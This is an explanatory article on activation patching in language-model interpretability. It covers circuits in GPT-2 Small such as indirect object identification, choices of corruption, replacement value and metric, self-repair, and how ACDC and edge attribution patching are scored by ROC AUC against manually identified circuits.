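# Activation patching and its scoring by ROC AUC against manually identified circuits in language models

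## What a circuit is and why its recovery is scored

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its intermediate values with values from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow. In language models, researchers usually use it to find a circuit, a small part of the model that carries out one task.

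Researchers found the first such circuits by hand. Since 2023 they have also written programs that search for circuits, and they need a way to check whether a program has found the right parts. One common way is to treat a circuit found by hand as the correct answer and measure the program's agreement with it by the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This area, or AUC, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for guessing.

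### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

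The stack looks like a pipeline in which each layer passes its result only to the next, but it does not work quite like that. Each head and each MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from that total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. If *e* is the initial embedding of the tokens, then the input to a component *v* is

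input(*v*) = *e* + the sum of output(*u*) over all components *u* that come before *v*,

apart from a normalisation step that rescales the total. Because this is a plain sum, each earlier component contributes a separate term to it. A head in layer 10 therefore has a direct connection to a head in layer 2, whatever the layers in between do. Elhage and colleagues write the strength of such a connection as a "virtual weight": the matrix with which the earlier layer writes to the stream, multiplied by the matrix with which the later layer reads from it.

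A researcher can draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the embedding at the start and the logits at the end. An edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is part of the sum that the second takes as input. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so a head in the last layer has 144 incoming edges, one from the embedding and 143 from the components in the eleven layers below. Adding up the incoming edges of every node gives 11,611 edges.

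The number of edges depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. An attention head reads the residual stream three times, to form a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Giving each of the three its own edges nearly triples the total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small. A researcher could also give every token position or every neuron its own node. The architecture limits which graphs are faithful to the computation but allows more than one, so two studies of "the same" circuit may use different graphs.

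A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) adopted this definition, and most later work on language models follows it. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the word with a finer-grained meaning, for the study of connections between neurons. Its nodes were features, meaning directions in a network's internal space that stand for something recognisable, rather than whole components.

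The definition depends mainly on the word "responsible", which is vague. Wang and colleagues make it testable by knocking out the nodes outside the proposed circuit, in their case by replacing each node's output with an average value, and checking how much of the behaviour remains. This doesn't settle how much must remain, or whether more than one subgraph could pass. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call "circuit" an operational term, whose meaning depends on the choice of graph, the method of selecting edges and the measure of success.

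### Indirect object identification

The standard worked example is a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives an unfinished sentence:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The natural next word is "Mary", because John is the giver and so the indirect object, the recipient, must be the other name. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it occurs in ordinary language and has a simple solution: list the names so far, strike out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

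Across 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. A difference of that size means that the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also tests GPT-2 Small on IOI and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two percentages probably differ because they use different criteria, since the correct name can have a higher logit than the other name but a lower one than some third word.

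The sentence above is a clean prompt, one that elicits the behaviour. Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one as closely as possible but lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. For IOI, Wang and colleagues keep the template and substitute three unrelated names, for instance:

"When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"

No name appears twice here, so the method of ruling out the repeated name doesn't apply, and neither Alice nor Bob is the single right answer.

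The two prompts are closely matched on purpose. To complete the clean sentence, a model has to do more than tell Mary from John. It also has to detect that the text is English, that the second clause has reached its verb, and that a name is likely to come next. Most of that computation is much the same on both prompts, so exchanging values between the two runs leaves it roughly unchanged. The exchange alters the part that depends on which names occur and which one repeats. The experiment therefore cannot reveal anything the two prompts share. A circuit that researchers find with this pair explains how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, but it explains little about how the model comes to predict a name at all.

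### Where patching comes from

Activation patching runs the model on one of the two prompts but replaces a chosen activation, meaning the value that some component computes, with its value from the run on the other prompt. If the output moves, that component carried information that differs between the prompts and on which the output depends. (The direction of the replacement, the measure of the output and the replacement value are all choices, and they affect the result.)

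*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to language models. The method measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In the paper, the treatment is an edit to the prompt, and the intermediate variable is a neuron or attention head.

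Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this rise passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron alone to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and computed the ratio again. In symbols, with *y* for the ratio and *z* for the neuron's value, the indirect effect is

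*y*(nurse prompt, with *z* from the man prompt) / *y*(nurse prompt) − 1,

averaged over many prompts. This is activation patching in all but name. It also escapes a difficulty that every drug trial faces: nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, whereas a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under any intervention.

Vig and colleagues ran a related experiment on GPT-2 Small, in which the edit swapped a pronoun and the intervention replaced attention weights. They found that intervening on 10 of the 144 heads together matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Results like this made the search for circuits look worthwhile, because a small subgraph would have explained very little if the effect had been spread evenly over the model.

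Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, for the stricter purpose of testing a hypothesis about what a network computes internally. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two at some internal location and then adds the third. The network is run on (1, 2, 3), but the value at that location is replaced with the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other output counts against it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later defined interchange interventions formally and extended the definition to a recursive form, in which the inserted value can itself come from a run with other interventions.

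The two traditions require different amounts of evidence. Geiger and colleagues use a particular algorithm to predict an output, then check whether it appears. Vig and colleagues measure the size of an effect, which shows that a component matters but not what it computes. Circuit discovery mostly relies on effect sizes and leaves interpretation for later. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues both measured effects and interpreted components by hand. They worked backwards from the logits by patching particular paths between components, examined what each head did, and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads.

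### From manual circuits to a score

Other teams soon published manual circuits for other tasks. They explained how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and how a four-layer model fills in variable names in Python documentation. Conmy and colleagues noticed that these studies shared a procedure. The researchers picked a behaviour, built a set of prompts that elicits it and chose a measure of performance. They decided how finely to divide the model into a graph. Then they ran a series of patching experiments to remove as many nodes and edges as they could, and often went back to adjust the prompts or the graph and start again.

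Stripping away edges is the slow step. There are some 33,000 of them, too many to test every combination, so a person has to decide at each stage where to look next. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the manual process as "slow and difficult to scale", and GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. Conmy and colleagues therefore automated this step alone with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that goes through the graph from output to input and removes each edge whose corruption makes little difference. Later methods estimate the effects of edges from gradients, or use optimisation to learn which edges to switch off.

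An algorithm of this sort will always return some subgraph, whether or not the subgraph means anything. To judge the result, Conmy and colleagues set two questions:

- Does the method identify the subgraph that corresponds to the algorithm the network actually implements?
- Does it leave out components that take no part in the behaviour?

A score for circuit recovery has to reflect both how many of the circuit's edges a method finds and how many other edges it wrongly includes. A method that returned the entire model would find every edge that matters, and one that returned no edges would include no wrong ones, but neither would have discovered anything. The share of edges classified correctly is also a poor score. The IOI circuit, as Conmy and colleagues encode it, has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's edges, so a method that returned none would still classify about 97% correctly.

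In the ACDC paper's headline result, one run on the task with the years selected 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. The run included no wrong edges, but it recovered only about a quarter of the manual circuit, which has 262 edges in the paper's encoding. It did include every type of component in the circuit. A more lenient threshold would have kept more edges, probably including some wrong ones. Any single threshold gives one compromise between recovering the circuit's edges and excluding others, which is a reason to examine the whole range of thresholds.

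Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as binary classification, in which a method classifies each edge of the graph as in the circuit or not. An ROC curve plots the share of circuit edges that the method includes against the share of all other edges that it includes, as the threshold varies. These two rates indicate how well the method finds the circuit and how well it leaves out everything else.

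Scoring a recovered circuit requires a correct label for each edge. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a model trained on ordinary text implements, so the labels come from circuits that earlier researchers reported. Conmy and colleagues call their metrics imperfect and warn that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task and found that circuits with different edges could perform the same computation. If so, there may be no single correct set of edges to label.

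To score a discovery method against a manual circuit, the researcher first patches the model to measure what its components or edges contribute, then assembles the important ones into a candidate circuit. Next, the researcher labels every edge in the graph according to whether it belongs to the manual circuit. The ROC curve and its area are computed from these labels, so the researcher should question them before reading much into the result.

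## Designing and running an activation patching experiment

### Three runs and a ratio

For one pair of prompts and one component, an activation patching experiment takes three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set them out as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of every component of interest.
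2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the chosen component's activation with the value saved in step 1, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

In denoising, researchers patch a value from a clean run into a corrupted run and look for patches that restore the clean answer. In noising, they patch a corrupted value into a clean run and check which patches disrupt that answer.

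The researcher repeats step 3 for every component and every pair of prompts, then averages over the pairs. With 500 pairs, patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small takes 72,000 runs. Testing all 32,923 edges of the finer graph would take more than 16 million. Many methods therefore use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the replacement with the do-operator, which in causal inference means forcing a variable to a value instead of letting its causes determine it. Let *m*(*x*) be the metric when the model runs on prompt *x*, let *A* be the chosen activation, and let *a*(*x*) be the value *A* normally takes on *x*. The third run then gives

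*m*(corrupted | do(*A* = *a*(clean))).

The size of the change depends on the task and the prompts, so Zhang and Nanda divide it by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. (Under noising the same ratio starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the behaviour breaks.)

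Take the IOI prompt in which John gives Mary a drink, and corrupt it by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the metric is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and that patching the clean output of one late head into the corrupted run gives −1.4. The normalised effect is

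(−1.4 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 2.1 / 7 = 0.3.

The model still prefers "John" after this patch, so a count of correct answers would have missed the head. Suppose a second head gives −4.2. Its effect is −0.7 / 7 = −0.1, so it works against the right answer on the clean prompt.

Averaging over prompts can mislead in two ways. First, if the corruption barely changes the output on some pair of prompts, the denominator for that pair is close to zero and its ratio can be enormous. It is safer to average the numerator and the denominator over all pairs before dividing. Second, opposite effects can cancel. A component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the rest averages to about zero, and the only sign is a wide spread around that mean. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, avoid this by measuring the size of the discrepancy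 on each prompt before averaging. They also point out that cancellation can be useful. In a set of questions about which of two animals is bigger, adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels any general preference for the more common animal name.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching locates only the parts of the model that process what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark.

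How much this matters for IOI depends on what the heads in the circuit do. Wang and colleagues sorted them into classes and labelled each by layer and number, counting from zero, so that 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9:

- Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads detect that a name has occurred before, and where.
- S-Inhibition Heads pass this on to the Name Mover Heads and turn their attention away from the repeated name.
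- Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the name they attend to into the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts in two ways and patched each head in turn. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. When they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one Name Mover Head, 9.9. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and left the last name alone, they detected all three Name Mover Heads, both Negative Name Mover Heads, and no other heads.

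This is likely because the second corruption removes "Mary" from the text. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head can redirect the Name Movers to a different name, but that name is not "Mary", so the metric barely changes. The experiment therefore measures an effect of about zero for the S-Inhibition Heads, even though they matter just as much as before. The problem is visible only when the list of important heads changes with the corruption, which is a good reason to try more than one corruption.

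Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt while exploring, because a small change narrows down what each component represents. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend changing everything the circuit is supposed to handle, such as all the names. The original and corrupted prompts must have the same number of tokens; otherwise, a value saved at one word would be patched in at a different word.

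### Choosing the replacement value

The corrupted prompt supplies replacement values that the model really computes on some text. Zeros, averages and random noise are the usual alternatives.

Replacing an activation with zeros is the simplest option and probably the worst. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, and zeroing that output removes the constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy and used means instead. Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes only the information that varies across those prompts. Averaging over IOI prompts would have kept the signal that some name is repeated, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template so that a given position always had the same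 grammatical role.

Zeros also interact badly with the normalisation step before the logits. The model divides the residual stream by a factor *S*, which is proportional to the stream's size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the factor drops to a smaller value *S′*, and everything left in the stream is magnified. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on the correct token's logit for a head in the last layer, with no other component after it to react:

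change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the head's direct effect.

The direct effect is the amount that the head adds to the logit. With an original logit of 15, a ratio *S*/*S′* of just 1.02 adds 0.3, enough to offset much of the loss from removing a head with a modest direct effect. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head mattered most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 100% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and on about 91% when they used values from other text. As a result, removing a head that plainly supports the right answer can make that answer *more* likely. Rushing and Nanda observed this with zeros, and they recommend either avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation.

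In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how models complete statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, and found that the effects of restoring MLPs were concentrated in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts and compared noise with token replacement, which might change "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". When they restored a window of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, there was a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

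The window also contributed to the peak. Restoring five MLPs together gave a maximum effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects, while restoring single MLPs gave only a weak peak. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the original result is an illusion. On addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. But the evidence that factual recall happens in a few particular MLPs looks much weaker if it depends on both the noise and the window.

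The IOI results disagreed too. This is what they detected when they corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name, over 500 prompts:

| Class of head (number in the manual circuit) | Replacement, logit difference | Replacement, probability | Noise, logit difference | Noise, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover (3) | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | none |
| S-Inhibition (4) | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.9, 8.6 |
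| Duplicate Token (2) | none | none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Induction (2) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Negative Name Mover (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7 | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Every combination missed Name Movers 9.6 and 10.0, one S-Inhibition Head, one Duplicate Token Head and one Induction Head. All the heads they detected were in the manual circuit.

Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful on both probability and KL divergence, although the head helps to detect the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur on real text. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the names, whereas under noise the two names receive 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values recovered only about half of the logit difference under noise (0.49), compared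 with all of it under token replacement (1.04). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement wherever a matching token exists.

### Patching nodes, edges and paths

Patching a node changes its output for every later component at once. To patch an edge, the researcher changes that output for one receiver only. Because the input to a component is a sum, this means exchanging one term. In the noising direction, the edge from *u* to *v* becomes

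input(*v*) = clean input(*v*) − clean output(*u*) + corrupted output(*u*),

while every other component that reads from *u* still receives the clean value.

The distinction between patching whole nodes and patching the connections between them matters whenever one component affects the output in more than one way. For example, A might influence the output only through B, or A might write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching whole nodes gives the same results in both cases. Patching the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes them because it has an effect only in the second case.

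Wang and colleagues used path patching to build the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. They first replaced each head's output only along its direct path to the logits, holding the other heads' outputs fixed, and found the Name Movers and the negative heads. They then looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, found the S-Inhibition Heads, and continued towards the input. Using path patching probably explains much of why they found 26 heads, while Zhang and Nanda detected about seven by patching whole heads. Zhang and Nanda conclude that recovering the full circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

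Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique to any set of routes from input to output. Take a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*. The input *x* appears four times, once for each path through the network, and a researcher can give each appearance its own value:

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

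Setting *x*₃ alone to the corrupted input tests whether *f*₁ uses what *f*₀ computed, and leaves the direct contributions of both layers in place.

They tried this on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, in a model with two attention layers. The standard explanation is that one head records the preceding token at each position, and an induction head in the next layer uses this to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed. When they kept only the paths this explanation requires, they accounted for 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads. This rose to 48.6% when they added paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position, and also let the induction heads' keys draw on the preceding token through all the first-layer heads. A list of important heads cannot express this difference, because it does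 not specify which inputs to each head matter.

The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so nobody tests them all. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching large pieces first, such as the whole residual stream at one position, and moving to paths only once these tests have narrowed the candidates. ACDC and most later automated methods patch edges rather than full paths.

### Choosing the metric

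Logit difference suits the transformer's structure because, apart from the normalisation step, a component that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. The difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both candidates' logits equally, such as a head that promotes names in general and so raises "Mary" and "John" alike.

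Probability is not linear in the logits, so the same contribution to a token's logit can look negligible or decisive depending on the token's starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which could raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%.

Probability also can't fall below zero, which explains a gap in the table. With token replacement, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10 caused a drop of 0.022, most of the possible decrease, but still fell short of the threshold. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative head. When the starting probability is this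 low, finding no harmful components is very weak evidence that there are none.

Logit difference can make damage to the model look like recovery, because the model strongly prefers the wrong name in the corrupted run and a damaging patch can weaken that preference. In the illustrative example above, a patch that removed all preference between the two names would move the metric from −3.5 to 0, a normalised effect of 0.5, without restoring anything about "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. A fall in the "John" logit with no rise in the "Mary" logit suggests damage. They still trust logit difference the most when metrics disagree.

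KL divergence, which Conmy and colleagues proposed for circuit discovery, compares the model's whole output distribution with the one from the clean run. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and it penalises departures in either direction, so leaving out the harmful heads cannot improve a circuit's score. But it also picks up changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability between "the" and "a".

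### Noising and denoising

Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two can give different results even in a circuit of three components. Heimersheim and Nanda consider components A and B that feed into C, the only one connected to the output. All three have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

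| Circuit | Noise A or B alone | Noise C | Denoise A or B alone | Denoise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | behaviour lost (0 AND 1 = 0) | behaviour lost | no change (1 AND 0 = 0) | behaviour restored |
| C = A OR B | no change (0 OR 1 = 1) | behaviour lost | behaviour restored (1 OR 0 = 1) | behaviour restored |

Noising finds all three parts of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit, and denoising does the reverse. Neither direction is better in general, because real models contain both arrangements. A head that needs both an earlier head's output and another input behaves like an AND gate, and two heads that can each do the same job behave like an OR gate.

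Denoising a late component also restores the effects of earlier components that feed into it, because its saved value was computed in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda give the hypothetical example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. An experimenter who used only denoising would therefore miss the head and report the neuron as the whole circuit.

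Denoising may therefore find only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes, without showing how the information got there. The sign of this is that a few late components have large effects and earlier ones have little or none. Noising would have revealed the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

An OR gate is harder to spot under noising because each part looks unimportant when tested alone. It shows only when the researcher noises several parts together and the combined effect far exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small is feasible, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Zhang and Nanda's comparisons used only denoising, so it is unclear how well their lists of missed heads would apply to noising.

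### Compensation after an ablation

OR gates matter in practice because models can contain redundant components, as Wang and colleagues found while checking the IOI circuit. They knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, which write the answer, at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching after this knockout, they found other heads now doing the copying. They named the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads.

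To measure compensation, researchers compare a component's direct effect on the logits with the total effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda define

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured this most thoroughly for whole attention layers, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the rest of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

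Some self-repair happens without backup heads, which work by a different mechanism. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found this effect in the IOI circuit. The two Negative Name Mover Heads suppress names that earlier heads are about to copy, so they have less to suppress once the Name Movers are removed. These two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the normalisation factor also offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

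Newer models may compensate more for ablations than GPT-2 does. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, even without intervention. The reversal grows with the size of that contribution, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the correction that would have followed it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, and they studied whole layers, so the consequences for patching single heads are unknown. Experience with GPT-2 Small may therefore not carry over to newer models.

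When the model compensates for a component, that component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, so a researcher who records only the total effect may discard it as weak. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very concerned about this, because if the model makes up 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. That holds on average, but Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original effect, so no constant factor can correct for it. They expect the most important heads to stand out anyway, since a few components have far larger effects than the rest. Borderline heads are easier to miss. If two heads contribute equally, the one the model compensates for more can fall below the threshold while the other stays in the circuit.

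## Turning patching effects into a candidate circuit

A patching experiment gives one number for each edge, but a circuit is a set of edges, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing which to keep. The researcher can measure every edge in the intact model and keep those with the largest effects, or remove edges one by one, measuring each in what remains of the model. The two methods can produce different circuits from the same model and prompts.

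### Ranking edges

The simplest procedure noises each edge separately, ranks them by how much the metric changes, and keeps the top *k*. One round of measurement gives a candidate circuit for every value of *k*, and each candidate contains all the smaller ones.

The drawback is that each score measures an edge's effect in an otherwise intact model, whereas a circuit has to work when every edge outside it is corrupted. Two edges that look unimportant separately may matter a great deal together. The top *k* edges also may not form connected paths. They can include an edge into a head but none of the edges out of it, in which case the edge into the head has no effect.

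This procedure is also slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ran it on the Python documentation task, where the four-layer model has 1,377 edges in Conmy and colleagues' encoding. They considered that it needed too much compute for their two tasks on GPT-2 Small.

### How ACDC prunes the graph

ACDC measures each edge in a graph from which it has already removed others. To run the model as a subgraph *H*, Conmy and colleagues give it the clean prompt but overwrite every edge outside *H* with its value from the corrupted prompt. They then compute *D*(*H*), the KL divergence between the full model's output and the subgraph's output, averaged over the prompts. For the complete graph, *D* is 0. Given a threshold *τ* above 0, the algorithm runs as follows:

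1. Let *H* be the complete graph.
2. Go through the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Remove the edge and compute *D* again. If *D* has risen by less than *τ*, leave the edge out for good; otherwise put it back.
4. After the last node, return *H*.

A small invented example shows what this does. An embedding E feeds two heads, A and B, in the same layer, and both heads feed the output O. There is also a direct edge from E to O, which makes five edges in all. The two heads do the same job, so corrupting one of them hardly matters. Suppose *D* is 0.05 with A→O removed, 0.03 with B→O removed and 0.90 with both removed, and that removing E→O always adds 0.02. With *τ* = 0.1, and testing A before B, ACDC proceeds like this:

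| Edge tested | *D* before | *D* without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→O | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | remove |
| B→O | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | keep |
| E→O | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | remove |
| E→B | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.85 | keep |
| E→A | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | remove |

The candidate circuit is E→B→O. The last test has no effect because A no longer has a route to the output.

If ACDC instead tests B→O before A→O, removing B→O raises *D* by only 0.03, so ACDC drops B and must then keep A→O. The resulting candidate, E→A→O, shares no edge with the previous one, even though the model and prompts are the same.

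Conmy and colleagues treat the testing order as a setting. By default, they test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. But on an induction task in a two-layer model, they got better results by testing each layer's heads in increasing order. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so a result that depends on their numbering is partly accidental.

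Changing the threshold can have the same effect as changing the order. With A tested first and *τ* lowered to 0.04, the rise of 0.05 is enough to keep A→O. Removing B→O then causes a rise of only 0.03, so ACDC removes it and returns E→A→O. This run and the stricter one each keep two edges, but they share none. ACDC's candidates therefore need not nest, unlike those from a ranking. A researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to run the whole algorithm once for each threshold.

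The threshold *τ* limits each rise in *D* but not the total, so small rises can add up, and a circuit found with a low threshold may still behave differently from the model. On the documentation task, Conmy and colleagues obtained a 34-edge circuit with a final KL divergence of 1.2 at *τ* = 0.095. At *τ* = 0.005, they obtained a 258-edge circuit with a divergence of 0.33, which is 66 times the threshold.

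### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with a linear estimate. Let *m*(*e*) be the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with one edge set to the value *e*. Patching that edge changes the metric from *m*(*e*_clean) to *m*(*e*_corr). A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

*m*(*e*_corr) ≈ *m*(*e*_clean) + (*e*_corr − *e*_clean) · ∇*m*(*e*_clean),

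where ∇*m* is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes with each coordinate of the edge's value. Moving *m*(*e*_clean) to the left leaves the estimated effect of the patch:

estimated effect = (*e*_corr − *e*_clean) · ∇*m*(*e*_clean).

For example, suppose an edge carries two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.1). The difference is (−2, 1), so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.9. If the metric is the logit difference, patching this edge should lower it by about 0.9.

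In edge attribution patching (EAP), Syed and colleagues compute this estimate for every edge, rank the edges by its absolute value and keep the top *k*.

It might seem that each edge would need its own gradient, but the input to a component *v* is a sum of the outputs of earlier components *u*. Adding a small amount to one term changes the sum by exactly that amount, so the gradient with respect to the term is the same as the gradient with respect to the whole input. All the edges into *v* share one gradient:

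score(*u*→*v*) = [corrupted output(*u*) − clean output(*u*)] · gradient at input(*v*).

One forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt give the outputs of every *u*. A single backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, gives the gradient at every *v*. When queries, keys and values are counted as separate inputs, GPT-2 Small has 157 components that send information and 445 inputs that receive it. The rest is multiplying stored vectors, which takes very little time compared with running the model.

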